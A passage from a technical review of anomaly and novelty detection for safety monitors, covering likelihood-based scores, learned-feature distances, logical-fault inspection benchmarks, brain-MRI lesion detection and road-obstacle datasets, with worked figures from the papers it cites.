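| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
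| SPEM | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity λ alone | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each of the older corrections does worse than guessing on at least one pair. SPEM does well on all ten pairs, but the similarity λ alone, without any likelihood, also does well on all ten and equals or beats SPEM on nine. Kim and Yoon also replaced the image with pure noise whose strength depended on λ, and the results were about as good. The flow was therefore mostly measuring how much noise they had put in.

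They defend the likelihood with a test on three pairs of datasets. They replaced λ with random numbers that only weakly separated the two sets in each pair (AUROC about 0.76), and SPEM then reached 0.78 to 0.82. But the plain likelihood, with no added noise, had already scored above 0.99 on those pairs. SPEM's success on the hard pairs is therefore better evidence for distances in learned features than for likelihood.

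### The cost of a rare event in bits

Diffusion models turn random noise into an image step by step. Premkumar (2026), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, estimated how much of the information the network supplies during this process concerns what the image shows. The paper compared the total with the information that images share with their class labels, which is how much knowing the label "dog" narrows down the possible images. The shared information was only about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ of the total. Most of the information goes into fine detail, much of which is common to all classes.

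Premkumar also had a model store information from the final steps, which add fine detail, in one code and information from the earlier steps in another. With handwritten digits, the code for the earlier steps formed clear clusters for the different digits, while the code for fine detail formed none.

These figures are estimates from trained networks, because nobody knows the true values for images. The information that a diffusion network supplies also isn't the same as an image's code length, but a rough calculation with code lengths gives a similar share. A label for one of ten equally common classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The Glow model in the first table encodes a new photograph in about 10,600 bits (3.464 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values), so the label's share is about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

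The rarity of a hazard is also a small item in this budget. Suppose a perfect density model scores a scene x that contains an event E, such as a child running into the road. Then

−log₂ p(x) = −log₂ P(E) − log₂ p(x | E).

If E occurs in one image in a million, the first term is log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits, or 0.0065 bits per dimension in a 32×32 colour image. The second term covers everything else in the image, including the texture of the road and the leaves on the trees.

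Ordinary images differ from one another by much more than 20 bits. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that the probability of an image varies significantly with its content. The results for house numbers allow a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores of both sets follow bell curves, an average gap of 1.075 bits per dimension and an AUROC of 0.083 imply a typical standard deviation of about 0.55 bits per dimension. (The two figures come from different Glow models, so the true value may be somewhat different.)

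The one-in-a-million event shifts the score by about 1/85 of that standard deviation. If nothing else about the image changed, the AUROC for detecting the event would be 0.503, and a threshold that flags 1% of normal images would flag 1.03% of images with the event. To shift the score by a full standard deviation, an event would have to be rarer than one in 10⁵⁰⁰. Even the small gap between the average training photograph and the average new one, 0.078 bits per dimension, is twelve times the shift from the one-in-a-million event.

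A child in the road also changes some pixels, but whether this raises or lowers the likelihood depends on texture. Suppose the hazard is a plain object of 6×6 pixels in front of a detailed background, and each of its 108 colour values takes 2 fewer bits to encode than those of the background it hides. The object then shortens the encoding by 216 bits, ten times what its rarity adds, so the hazardous image has a higher likelihood than the safe one. An object with an intricate pattern would lower the likelihood instead.

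A likelihood ratio could in theory isolate the 20 bits by cancelling the other 10,600, but only if the two models agreed on those to well within 0.2%. Premkumar expects the share of label information to shrink further at higher resolutions, because fine detail grows with the number of pixels, while the number of classes limits how much information a label can contain.

### Coordinates as weights

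Better generative models can't solve the problem by giving hazards a density of zero, because hazardous road scenes occur in ordinary driving. That is true even if a perfect model would give house numbers zero density. Le Lan and Dinh discuss the view that it would, because familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, and that the paradox must therefore come from errors in the model. They reply that adding the slightest Gaussian noise to either set of images makes its density positive everywhere.

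Their own argument is that even a perfect density depends on the choice of coordinates. If an invertible function f re-expresses an input x as f(x), the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) ÷ |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching spreads the same probability over a larger volume, which lowers the density. The new description contains the same information, and every event keeps its probability, but the ranking of inputs by density can change completely.

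For example, suppose the gap between a car and the vehicle ahead is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100 metres. If the monitor measures the gap in metres, every gap has the same density, so density gives no basis for flagging any of them. A stereo camera measures something close to the inverse of the gap, u = 1/gap. The density of u is proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of 50 metres has 50² ÷ 2² = 625 times the density of a gap of 2 metres. A monitor that uses u would flag the short gaps first.

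Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give every input x any density s(x), as long as s is continuous and stays above some positive minimum. They stretch one coordinate by a factor of p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) ÷ (p(x)/s(x)) = s(x). Even if the distribution must stay the same, say a standard bell curve, some change of coordinates swaps the densities of any two inputs, such as a normal one and an anomalous one, so the typicality score fails as well.

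They also built an example with ordinary pixel colours. Black pixels in the image are a thousand times as common as white ones, but they are spread over a thousand times as many shades, so both have the same density. A person would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies, but a perfect density model would flag a particular dark grey that is hard to tell from black.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that pixels, which may seem like the natural coordinates for images, result from many design decisions. Manufacturers tune the colour response of their sensors, and software adjusts the range of brightness and shrinks the image. The choice of coordinates could therefore affect the ranking in practice, even though, as they concede, people rarely distort inputs to mislead a detector.

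Even pixel brightness has two natural scales: the value v that image files usually store, and the physical light intensity, which is roughly v^2.2. If one image has stored values around 0.4 and another around 0.5, switching to light intensity raises the darker image's log density relative to the brighter one's by 1.2 × log₂(0.5/0.4) = 0.39 bits per dimension. That is sixty times the reduction from the one-in-a-million event. The reply therefore rules out the most contrived coordinates but doesn't settle which sensible ones to use.

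The choice of coordinates therefore determines how much each kind of change counts. Stretching the coordinates around a type of situation lowers its density and makes the monitor more sensitive to it. An engineer who knew the hazard h(x) of every input could apply the construction with s(x) = 1/(1 + h(x)), and a density threshold would then flag exactly the most hazardous inputs. But all the knowledge about safety would come from h, so the engineer could get the same result by putting a threshold on h directly.

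A ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. Someone still has to choose the second density, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. Ren and colleagues based theirs on randomly altered data, and Serrà and colleagues used a file compressor. Neither contains information about harm. Discrete data involve similar choices. For example, the probability of an agent's text depends on how engineers split it into units.

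### Likelihood on tables of measurements

Likelihood works much better when the input is a row of a table, such as a set of sensor readings. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, against 0.836 for the runner-up. It did worse than guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) on only one dataset, about yeast, where it scored 0.465 and eight of the other detectors also scored below 0.5.

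Kim and colleagues call a dataset paradoxical only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and each of those wins by a clear margin. None of the 47 datasets met this definition, but it is demanding, because a single narrow win is enough to rule out a paradox. Few AUROCs were below 0.5, and no other detector beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any dataset. Each of these results is stronger evidence against a paradox.

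They give two reasons for the difference from images. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, whereas even a small colour image has 3,072 values. The columns are also less closely related than neighbouring pixels. By one estimate, the number of independent directions in which the data vary is at most 2% of the number of values per image in four standard image sets, but 70% of the number of columns in one of the tables.

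Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by reducing images to fewer components. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the familiar set and house numbers as the novel one, going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.08 to 0.35, so the paradox weakened but didn't disappear. With house numbers as the familiar set, where likelihood had worked well, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.86.

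Rare events also stand out more in a table than in an image. A one-in-a-million event adds 2 bits per dimension in a table with ten columns, compared with 0.0065 in a small colour image, and the table has far less irrelevant detail to hide it. Likelihood may therefore work better for a monitor that tracks a robot's speed, motor current and distance to the nearest obstacle than for one that looks at its camera images, although the likelihoods will still depend on whether the engineers record the distance or its inverse.

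## Whether learned features remove the problem

A trained network can turn a camera image into something like a short row of meaningful measurements. In its next-to-last layer, an image classifier condenses each picture into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, and uses them to choose a label. Since the correct label doesn't depend on the lighting, training favours features that stay much the same when the lighting changes. Distances between features should therefore avoid many of the failures of pixel scores, as feature similarity did in Kim and Yoon's tests.

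### Two distances and a confidence score

Let z be the features of an input x. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from the nearest class of training images:

M(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

μ_c is the average of the features in class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies within classes and how the features vary together. Strictly, M is the square of the distance. If the features are uncorrelated, a shift of 0.5 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds (0.5/0.1)² = 25 to the score. The same shift in a feature with a standard deviation of 2 adds about 0.06. The less a feature varies among familiar images, the more a given shift in it adds to the score, whether or not the feature has anything to do with danger.

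The nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume that classes form bell curves. Engineers store the features zᵢ of the training images and average the distances to the k nearest:

d(x) = (1/k) × Σ ‖z − zᵢ‖, summed over the k nearest zᵢ.

The third score is the classifier's confidence in its answer:

C(x) = max over classes c of p(c | x),

where p(c | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class c. Low confidence triggers the alarm. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so a classifier that knows only cars and trucks must divide 100% between them even when the picture shows a dog.

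Engineers apply scores like these to brain scans, to the features of networks that predict a robot's failures, and to the internal activations of language models.

### Familiar features and confident mistakes

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that no small change to these scores can make them reliable. A large feature distance means the network's representation of the input is unusual. Low confidence means the network assigns no label a high probability. An input can come from a different distribution without either being true.

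In their simplest experiment, they trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. The training did not require the network to encode what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet to estimate how much of the error any feature detector could avoid. They collected features for familiar photographs and for three unfamiliar sets: objects from other classes (ImageNet-OOD), close-up textures, and plants and animals. They then trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. Even with these labels, which a real detector never has, the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the harder sets from the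 familiar photographs. They call its remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear detector, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better.

Even when the features contain the relevant difference, irrelevant features can obscure it, much as averaging over pixels can obscure a small object in an image. Keeping only the components that best revealed a particular unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with one of the networks, the best components for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures, plants and animals. To choose components this way, an engineer would have to know what kind of novelty to expect.

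Modelling the familiar features more accurately doesn't solve this. The Mahalanobis distance is, up to a constant and a factor of two, a negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian centred on the nearest class. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix Σ towards the identity matrix, the likelihood of familiar images fell, but the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

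Classifiers can be confident about unfamiliar images and unsure about familiar ones. A small classifier trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Larger networks were as confident about photographs of striped patterns as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar sets, a confidence threshold that passed 95% of familiar images also passed 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. Familiar photographs that show several kinds of object get low confidence because more than one label fits. Confidence scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

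The second failure matters less for safety than for novelty detection. If a car's classifier gives "pedestrian" and "signpost" similar scores for the same shape, slowing down is sensible even if the training data contain plenty of both. Guérin and colleagues, who judge monitors by the errors they catch, would count an alarm in this case as a success whenever the classifier's answer was wrong. Missing the dogs that pass as trucks is a failure by either standard, since the input is novel and the answer is wrong.

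### Bigger networks, combined scores and practice outliers

Larger networks and training sets improve detection. With 5% of familiar images flagged, the confidence score missed 83% of ImageNet-OOD with a small network, ResNet-18, and 56% with the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on an internet-scale image collection. The oracle's error was still above 5% with that version of DINOv2. Part of the benefit of larger training sets may also come from making the test easier. Li and colleagues saw detection improve abruptly in networks trained on ImageNet-21K, but ImageNet-OOD's images come from that collection, so they weren't really unfamiliar to those networks.

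Adding the Mahalanobis and confidence scores together helped some networks with textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. If the network gives a dog the same features as a cat, the classifier's confidence can't distinguish them either, because the classifier computes that confidence from the same features.

Outlier exposure changes the training instead. Engineers add a set of practice outliers and train the network to give every class the same probability on them:

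loss = (classification error on normal images) + α × (distance from equal probabilities on outliers).

In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection on most of the unfamiliar sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the practice outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, including some with artificial fog and snow. A driving system with the same trade-off would detect unfamiliar objects better but recognise fewer pedestrians in bad weather.

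A related idea is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class but failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another option is to measure how much several plausible versions of a network disagree. This worked less well as the training set grew, because more data makes the versions agree even on unfamiliar inputs.

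Li and colleagues instead want to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Like a likelihood ratio, this estimate requires assumptions about the other distribution. They concede that in autonomous driving the unfamiliar cases are different each time.

### A surplus screw has familiar features

Factory inspection is a good test of what features leave out, because engineers can state exactly what a normal product contains. The machine-vision company MVTec published an inspection benchmark, MVTec LOCO, with 3,644 images of five kinds of product. Some of the faults are structural, such as scratches, dents and contamination. Others are logical, meaning that a required object is missing or a permitted object is in the wrong place. Many road hazards resemble the logical faults. A pedestrian in the road, like a washer in the wrong compartment, is a familiar object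 whose position is the problem.

Many inspection systems compare small patches rather than whole images. PatchCore, for example, stores the features of patches from normal images and measures how far each patch of a new image is from its nearest stored neighbours. The highest patch score becomes the score of the image. This suits scratches, because one damaged patch is enough to raise an alarm, however normal the rest of the image looks. But the method can miss a surplus screw, whose patches look like those of any other screw, or a missing screw, which leaves only patches of ordinary background.

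Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *LogiCo*, measured an AUROC of 0.991 for PatchCore on an older benchmark whose faults are mainly structural, but only 0.756 on LOCO. Dinomaly, a stronger detector that reconstructs features instead of pixels, reached 0.930 on LOCO's structural faults and 0.737 on its logical ones. The gap can be wider for a single product. EfficientAD, which compares a pretrained network's features with predictions from networks trained only on normal images, scored 0.891 for structural faults and 0.581 for logical ones on bags of screws.

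Sugawara and Imamura (2024), in *PUAD*, call some of these anomalies "unpicturable" because no single spot in the image is wrong. Their detector adds a Mahalanobis distance, computed on features averaged over the whole image, to EfficientAD. This raised the overall AUROC on LOCO from 0.907 to 0.931. But averaging brings back dilution. If a surplus screw covers 2% of the patches, the average moves by only 2% of the difference between screw and background. The distance can reveal the screw only if the averages of normal images vary less than that in the same direction. On screw bags, the AUROC was 0.811.

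Feature detectors also still depend on what is in the training data. McIntosh and Albu (2026), in *BAAF*, show PatchCore missing obvious defects because the same defects were among its training images. To fix this, they train detectors on separate parts of the data and discard the images that most of them flag. When a tenth of the training images were defective, this filtering raised the AUROC of eight detectors by 0.171 on average. The method relies on defects being rare and varied, so it might not remove examples of a recurring hazard, such as routine near misses in driving data.

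### Maps of parts

Detectors do much better on logical anomalies when they represent the parts of a product explicitly. *SALAD* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2025) turns each image into a composition map that labels each pixel with its part type. The method outlines possible parts with one pretrained network and sorts them into six types using features from another. It then trains a small third network to produce the map directly from the image.

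Fučka and colleagues create artificial faults by erasing a part from a map or pasting in a part from another map. Two more networks learn to restore the normal map and to mark where it differs from the faulty one. A surplus screw appears in the map as an extra shape, even though its patches look normal in the photograph. The final score is the sum of this result, EfficientAD's score and a Mahalanobis distance computed from the average features of each part type.

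SALAD reached an AUROC of 96.1% on LOCO, with 96.5% for logical and 95.7% for structural anomalies. For logical anomalies in screw bags, it scored 93.9% and EfficientAD scored 58.1%. Removing the networks that check the composition map reduced the logical score by 3.5 points. That drop understates the value of the maps, because the remaining detector still used them to average features part by part. Zhang and colleagues got 93.2% overall when they ran SALAD themselves, so the exact figure depends on the set-up.

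Their own system, LogiCo, needs only the names of the parts, such as "peach" and "orange", and finds them with a network that links text to images. It replaces the features of each patch with the average for its part, which discards texture but keeps the layout. Another network then learns to restore normal features from maps with artificial faults. LogiCo reached 96.3% on LOCO, but its score for logical anomalies fell from 96.5% to 90.1% without an additional network that detects the wrong number of parts.

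### Logical anomalies among visual distractions

Nakata, Zou and colleagues (2026) built *VID-AD*, a harder benchmark of 10,395 images whose anomalies are all logical. It has ten scenarios with two kinds of rule each. In one scenario, a tray must hold two bolts, two washers and two nuts, with each kind in its own bin. They photographed every scenario on a white background, on cables, on mesh, in low light and out of focus. They trained each detector on 50 normal images taken under the same condition as its test images, so the backgrounds and lighting were distracting but not novel.

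PatchCore had an average AUROC of 0.445. PaDiM, which fits a bell curve to the features at each position in the image, had 0.378. Both did worse than an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which had 0.452. Distracting backgrounds can't be the main reason, because both detectors did even worse on the plain white background, where PatchCore had 0.404 and PaDiM had 0.348. CSAD, a detector that uses composition maps, averaged 0.662.

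Nakata and colleagues' own detector works on text. A vision-language model describes each photograph, prompted to cover the attributes the rules depend on, such as counts, colours, positions and relative lengths. A text network then learns to separate these descriptions from altered versions that contradict them. The score is based on the average distance to the five nearest descriptions of normal images. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.831 and stayed between 0.811 and 0.848 under all five conditions.

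PatchCore also relies on nearest-neighbour distances, so the gain came mostly from what the detector compared. The prompt supplied knowledge that the images alone did not. In the scenario with coloured sticks, one rule concerned the sticks' relative lengths. The descriptions sometimes left these out, and when they did, the distances between descriptions could not reveal a violation of that rule.

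Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SGDB*, use even more explicit knowledge. Their system identifies the objects, measures them and checks the results against rules that engineers have written down. For a measurement m whose normal range runs from L to U, the penalty is

r = max(0, L − m, m − U) ÷ b,

where b sets the scale. In one bag, a screw measured 428 pixels when the upper limit was 363, so the excess was 65 pixels.

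The table compares AUROCs on the two benchmarks. The LOCO figures for the first four detectors come from Fučka et al. and Zhang et al. Nakata et al. tested EfficientAD and CSAD on VID-AD, and Ji et al. tested the others.

| Detector | LOCO, structural | LOCO, logical | VID-AD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EfficientAD | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.539 |
| CSAD | 0.940 | 0.967 | 0.662 |
| SALAD | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.697 |
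| LogiCo | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.704 |
| SGDB | not tested | 0.982 | 0.936 |

SALAD and LogiCo, which looked close to solving LOCO, score about 0.25 lower in AUROC on VID-AD. Clutter may explain some of the drop, but VID-AD also has different rules and far fewer training images per task. SALAD scored 1.00 in a scenario about the colours and lengths of tapes. It scored 0.43 in one where a rope's colour has to match a written label, and a map of part types doesn't include the label's text.

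The comparison behind SGDB's lead is uneven because SGDB needs annotated parts as well as written rules, and Ji and colleagues looked at the public test images while developing it. SGDB also raised false alarms on 11.4% of normal VID-AD images, compared with 1.4% on LOCO.

### What the training task leaves out

Learned features largely fix the failure to detect fine texture, as PatchCore's score of 0.991 on mostly structural faults shows. They can also prevent many false alarms about lighting, because engineers design and train networks to give the same answer when only the lighting changes. That insensitivity is a problem when the change is itself a hazard. A network that recognises objects equally well in clear air and thin mist may produce nearly the same features for both, so a feature detector could miss the mist that Mantegazza and colleagues' whole-frame autoencoder detected well.

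Le Lan and Dinh's point about coordinates also applies to learned features, because choosing a network to supply them means choosing which differences count. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, and so are the breeds within each species, a likelihood computed over breeds is 100 times lower for any dog than for any cat. A likelihood computed over species is the same for both. Species are the better choice for an engineer who wants to detect other animals, but nothing in the images determines that.

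A network can likewise learn to label pedestrians without encoding whether they are on the pavement or in the road, in which case the feature distance will be about the same for both. A network that has to predict when the car should brake must encode that distinction.

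## Measured misses in brain scans and road scenes

Experts have outlined the tumours in large public collections of brain scans, so researchers can count what a novelty detector misses and sort the misses by size. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) did this in *MIRTO* for four detectors on MRI scans of 312 people with brain tumours.

### Large and small lesions

All four detectors learned only from scans of healthy brains. Three score residuals, the differences between a scan and its rebuilt version. REFLECT compresses the scan, moves the compressed version towards healthy ones in a single step and rebuilds the scan from the result. UCCD and cDDPM add noise to the scan and use a diffusion model to remove it. AnomalyDINO compares the features of patches, as PatchCore does, without rebuilding the scan. Every detector scores each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel.

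Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee set the thresholds on scans from 24 other patients, allowing each detector to mark an average of up to 20 cubic centimetres (cm³) of tumour-free tissue per scan. They counted a connected region of tumour as a lesion if its volume was at least 0.05 cm³. To detect a lesion, the detector had to mark a region whose overlap with it made up at least 10% of the total volume the two covered together. Lesions counted as small if they were below 17.4 cm³, the volume of a ball about 3.2 cm across.

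| Detector | Large lesions found (of 307) | Small lesions found (of 165) |
|---|---:|---:|
| REFLECT | 281 (91.5%) | 6 (3.6%) |
| UCCD | 306 (99.7%) | 12 (7.3%) |
| cDDPM | 302 (98.4%) | 12 (7.3%) |
| AnomalyDINO | 97 (31.6%) | 2 (1.2%) |

The three residual-based detectors found nearly all the large lesions and almost none of the small ones. For each, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a lesion's volume multiplied the odds of detection by more than 100. Of the three, only REFLECT clearly benefited from higher contrast with normal brain tissue, which multiplied its odds of detection by about 7.

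The k·c²/N dilution can't explain these misses, because the detectors apply the threshold to each voxel instead of averaging over the scan. Blurring may explain some of them. REFLECT smooths its residuals and computes half its score at one-eighth of the scan's resolution, which spreads a small lesion's score over the tissue around it. The detectors also make many false marks. Each was allowed to wrongly mark 20 cm³, which is more than the volume of any small lesion.

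The overlap rule is harder to satisfy for small lesions, but it isn't the main cause of the misses. UCCD marked 14 of the lesions it missed, but too inaccurately to count. Even if all 14 were small and had counted, it would have found 26 of the 165 small lesions, or 16%. Counting REFLECT's inaccurate marks in the same way would bring it to 25%.

### Detectors that miss the same lesions

Running several detectors and responding to an alarm from any of them helps only if they miss different lesions. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee measured the overlap in misses with the Jaccard index, the number of lesions that both detectors missed divided by the number that at least one missed. It is 0 if the detectors share no misses and 1 if they miss the same lesions. For pairs of residual-based detectors, it ranged from 0.805 to 0.938.

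If two detectors miss a and b lesions, and the Jaccard index is J, then

lesions missed by both = J × (a + b) ÷ (1 + J).

UCCD missed 154 lesions and cDDPM missed 158, with an index of 0.938, so about 151 of the lesions they missed were the same. Adding cDDPM to UCCD would therefore recover about three lesions, but it would also add cDDPM's false marks. Adding REFLECT instead would recover about two.

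AnomalyDINO works differently, but by the same formula it found only about three of the lesions that UCCD missed. Its index with UCCD is only 0.402, mainly because it missed 373 lesions, far more than UCCD did, so the low index is not good evidence that it is a better partner.

Lesion size accounts for much of the overlap in misses. UCCD and cDDPM each missed 153 of the 165 small lesions, so the index would have been about 0.83 even if they had missed them independently. The high index is so only modest evidence that the two detectors fail for the same specific reason. Whatever the reason, the overlap suggests that combining them would help little.

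### Raised scores below the threshold

Most of the missed lesions had somewhat raised scores. Of UCCD's 154 misses, 123 scored above the median of the patient's healthy brain tissue, but the threshold didn't select them. The figures were 135 of 185 for REFLECT and 137 of 158 for cDDPM. This suggests that the scores contained some information about these lesions and that a better threshold might have detected them.

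However, half of all healthy tissue also scores above the median. When Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee doubled the allowance for false marks to 40 cm³, UCCD wrongly marked 31.8 cm³ per scan, up from 18.9, but found only 10 small lesions, down from 12. A lower threshold probably joins separate marks into larger regions, which match small lesions less well.

They also compared small lesions with equal areas of healthy-looking tissue around them. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.56, close to chance, so the raised scores may have depended more on the part of the brain than on the lesion. This evidence is weak because it comes from older score maps with alignment errors, which could themselves push the AUROC towards chance.

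*SurvAD* (2026) describes a similar problem in diffusion-based anomaly detection. If the model partly repairs a subtle defect, the residual looks like an ordinary error in fine detail. A second network can use further evidence from the image to adjust the scores, but when it could lower them without limit, it learned to erase subtle defects. *SurvAD* therefore limits how far this network can lower a score but not how far it can raise one.

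A standard measure of accuracy can also reward detectors for discarding small lesions. The Dice score compares the marked region with the true one:

Dice = 2 × shared volume ÷ (marked volume + true volume).

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee show that deleting a marked region raises the Dice score whenever the fraction of the region that is tumour is less than half the current score. UCCD's average score was 0.54. On a scan with that score, deleting a region that is one-quarter tumour would raise the score, even if the region contained the only mark on a small lesion. One clean-up method raised UCCD's average Dice score by 0.085 over a plain threshold with the same volume of false marks. With the threshold unchanged, the method cut the number of small lesions found from 12 to 4.

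### What counts as a lesion

REFLECT found 287 of 472 lesions, a sensitivity of 0.608. If fragments smaller than 0.05 cm³ also count as lesions, the total rises to 5,473 and the sensitivity falls to 0.052, although REFLECT's output is the same. None of the detectors found any of the 5,001 additional fragments.

Many of these fragments are probably artefacts of the outlines. The count of 5,473 treats voxels as connected only if they share a face, and it drops to 1,685 if touching at an edge or corner also counts. The lower sensitivity is therefore poor evidence that REFLECT misses 95% of the lesions a doctor would care about. The gap between large and small lesions in the table is better evidence, because it excludes the fragments.

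Scoring whole images can hide the gap. An MRI scan is a stack of flat slices, which can be ranked by their highest voxel score. When slices were ranked this way, the residual-based detectors separated those with tumour from those without it with an AUROC of 0.887 to 0.907. A score that measured only the area of brain in each slice reached 0.884, because tumours tend to appear in the large slices near the middle. An AUROC near 0.9 therefore does not by itself show that a detector responds to tumours. The detectors did contribute some information of their own, since they performed clearly worse when a patient's scores were replaced with those of similar patients.

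### Other diseases and scanners

The tumour results come from one collection of patients and one type of MRI image. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*. They trained eight detectors on healthy scans from six scanners, with almost 3,000 scans of each of two image types, and tested them on tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis and another condition with mostly small lesions.

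The best detector, Disyre, had an average Dice score of 0.645 on tumours but 0.172 on multiple sclerosis. PatchCore's score fell from 0.372 to 0.015. The two diseases differ in more than lesion size, so the stroke results are a better test of how size affects detection. Frotscher and colleagues sorted stroke patients into four groups by total lesion volume, and every detector's score fell as the volume decreased.

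Part of this decline comes from the Dice score itself. If a detector marks a cube-shaped lesion with exactly the right shape but one voxel to the side, the Dice score is 0.975 for a cube 40 voxels wide and 0.75 for one 4 voxels wide. Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, reviewed 33 studies and likewise found higher scores for large, compact lesions than for small or diffuse ones. They warn that the studies' methods vary too much to attribute the difference to the diseases. The counts of lesions found and missed avoid much of the Dice score's sensitivity to lesion size.

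Training on more healthy scans barely improved most of the detectors. When Frotscher and colleagues repeated the training with only 3% of the scans, all but one of the detectors they retrained had almost the same average Dice score on their validation scans. They also found that all the detectors wrongly marked more tissue in older healthy people, probably because brains change with age and these harmless changes raised the score, as the new wallpaper did.

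*The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 result by Felix Meissen and colleagues, who applied a brightness threshold to FLAIR images, a type of MRI image in which many lesions look bright. After a simple contrast adjustment, the threshold found tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions better than most autoencoder-based detectors did. This suggests that those detectors added little to what brightness alone reveals. The threshold would miss a lesion about as bright as the surrounding tissue, and autoencoders may miss it too, because low contrast tends to leave only a small residual, as in factory inspection.

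Newer detectors do better against this baseline, though not on every measure. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee gave their four detectors only T2 images, another MRI type. At an equal volume of false marks, the residual-based detectors beat a brightness threshold on T2 by 0.44 to 0.46 in Dice score. FLAIR brightness also had a lower Dice score than the residual-based detectors, but it ranked the voxels within a patient better on average than any of the four. The comparison with FLAIR isn't quite fair, because the detectors never received FLAIR images.

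Kascenas and colleagues also found that the choice of training noise matters. They trained a network to remove artificial noise from healthy images, much as Collin and De Vleeschouwer did with painted stains. Noise that varied from pixel to pixel worked badly, as did noise that shifted the whole image at once. Blotches about 8 pixels wide in a 128-pixel image worked well for tumours. The scale of the noise therefore influences which anomalies the network removes, and a good scale for tumours may be too coarse for tiny lesions.

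### Obstacles on the road

A small object on the road can be dangerous by itself, whereas a small lesion may lie next to a large tumour that the detector has already found. *Lost and Found* (2016) introduced a dataset of 112 stereo video sequences with 37 types of obstacle, including lost cargo. It lists size and material as factors in how hazardous an obstacle is to a self-driving car. It also treats some very flat objects (under 5 cm high) as non-hazardous and leaves them out of the results, which is reasonable for a flattened carton but not for a board with nails in it.

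*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) found that very small obstacles are frequent in all the road datasets it compared, but this doesn't show how often detectors miss them. An overall score doesn't show this either, because a detector could get the same score by missing obstacles of every size equally or by missing mostly small ones. The road evidence is therefore weaker than the brain-scan evidence, where the counts are separate.

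Distance makes the problem worse. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced a test set, RoadObstacle21, that deliberately varies the distance to an obstacle between images of the same scene. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and produces images of 1920×1080 pixels. A box 20 cm wide and 20 cm high covers about 64 pixels at a distance of 50 metres, or 0.003% of the image. At 10 metres it covers 1,600 pixels. But a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once, so an alarm at 10 metres comes too late. A test that weights both images equally gives that alarm as much credit as one at 50 metres.

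The background also affects results. Some simple methods did relatively well on *Lost and Found*, which *SegmentMeIfYouCan* attributes to the dataset's limited variety of road surfaces. RoadObstacle21 therefore includes gravel and cracked roads. Almost any object stands out on a smooth grey road, so good results there may not carry over to roads where cracks and patches also stand out.

These datasets also contain little information about harm. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that RoadObstacle21 covers 31 types of obstacle but labels them all "obstacle". *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* removed objects from one dataset if they weren't on the road. That makes sense for a test of road obstacles, but it discards useful comparisons, such as the same object in the lane and beside it.

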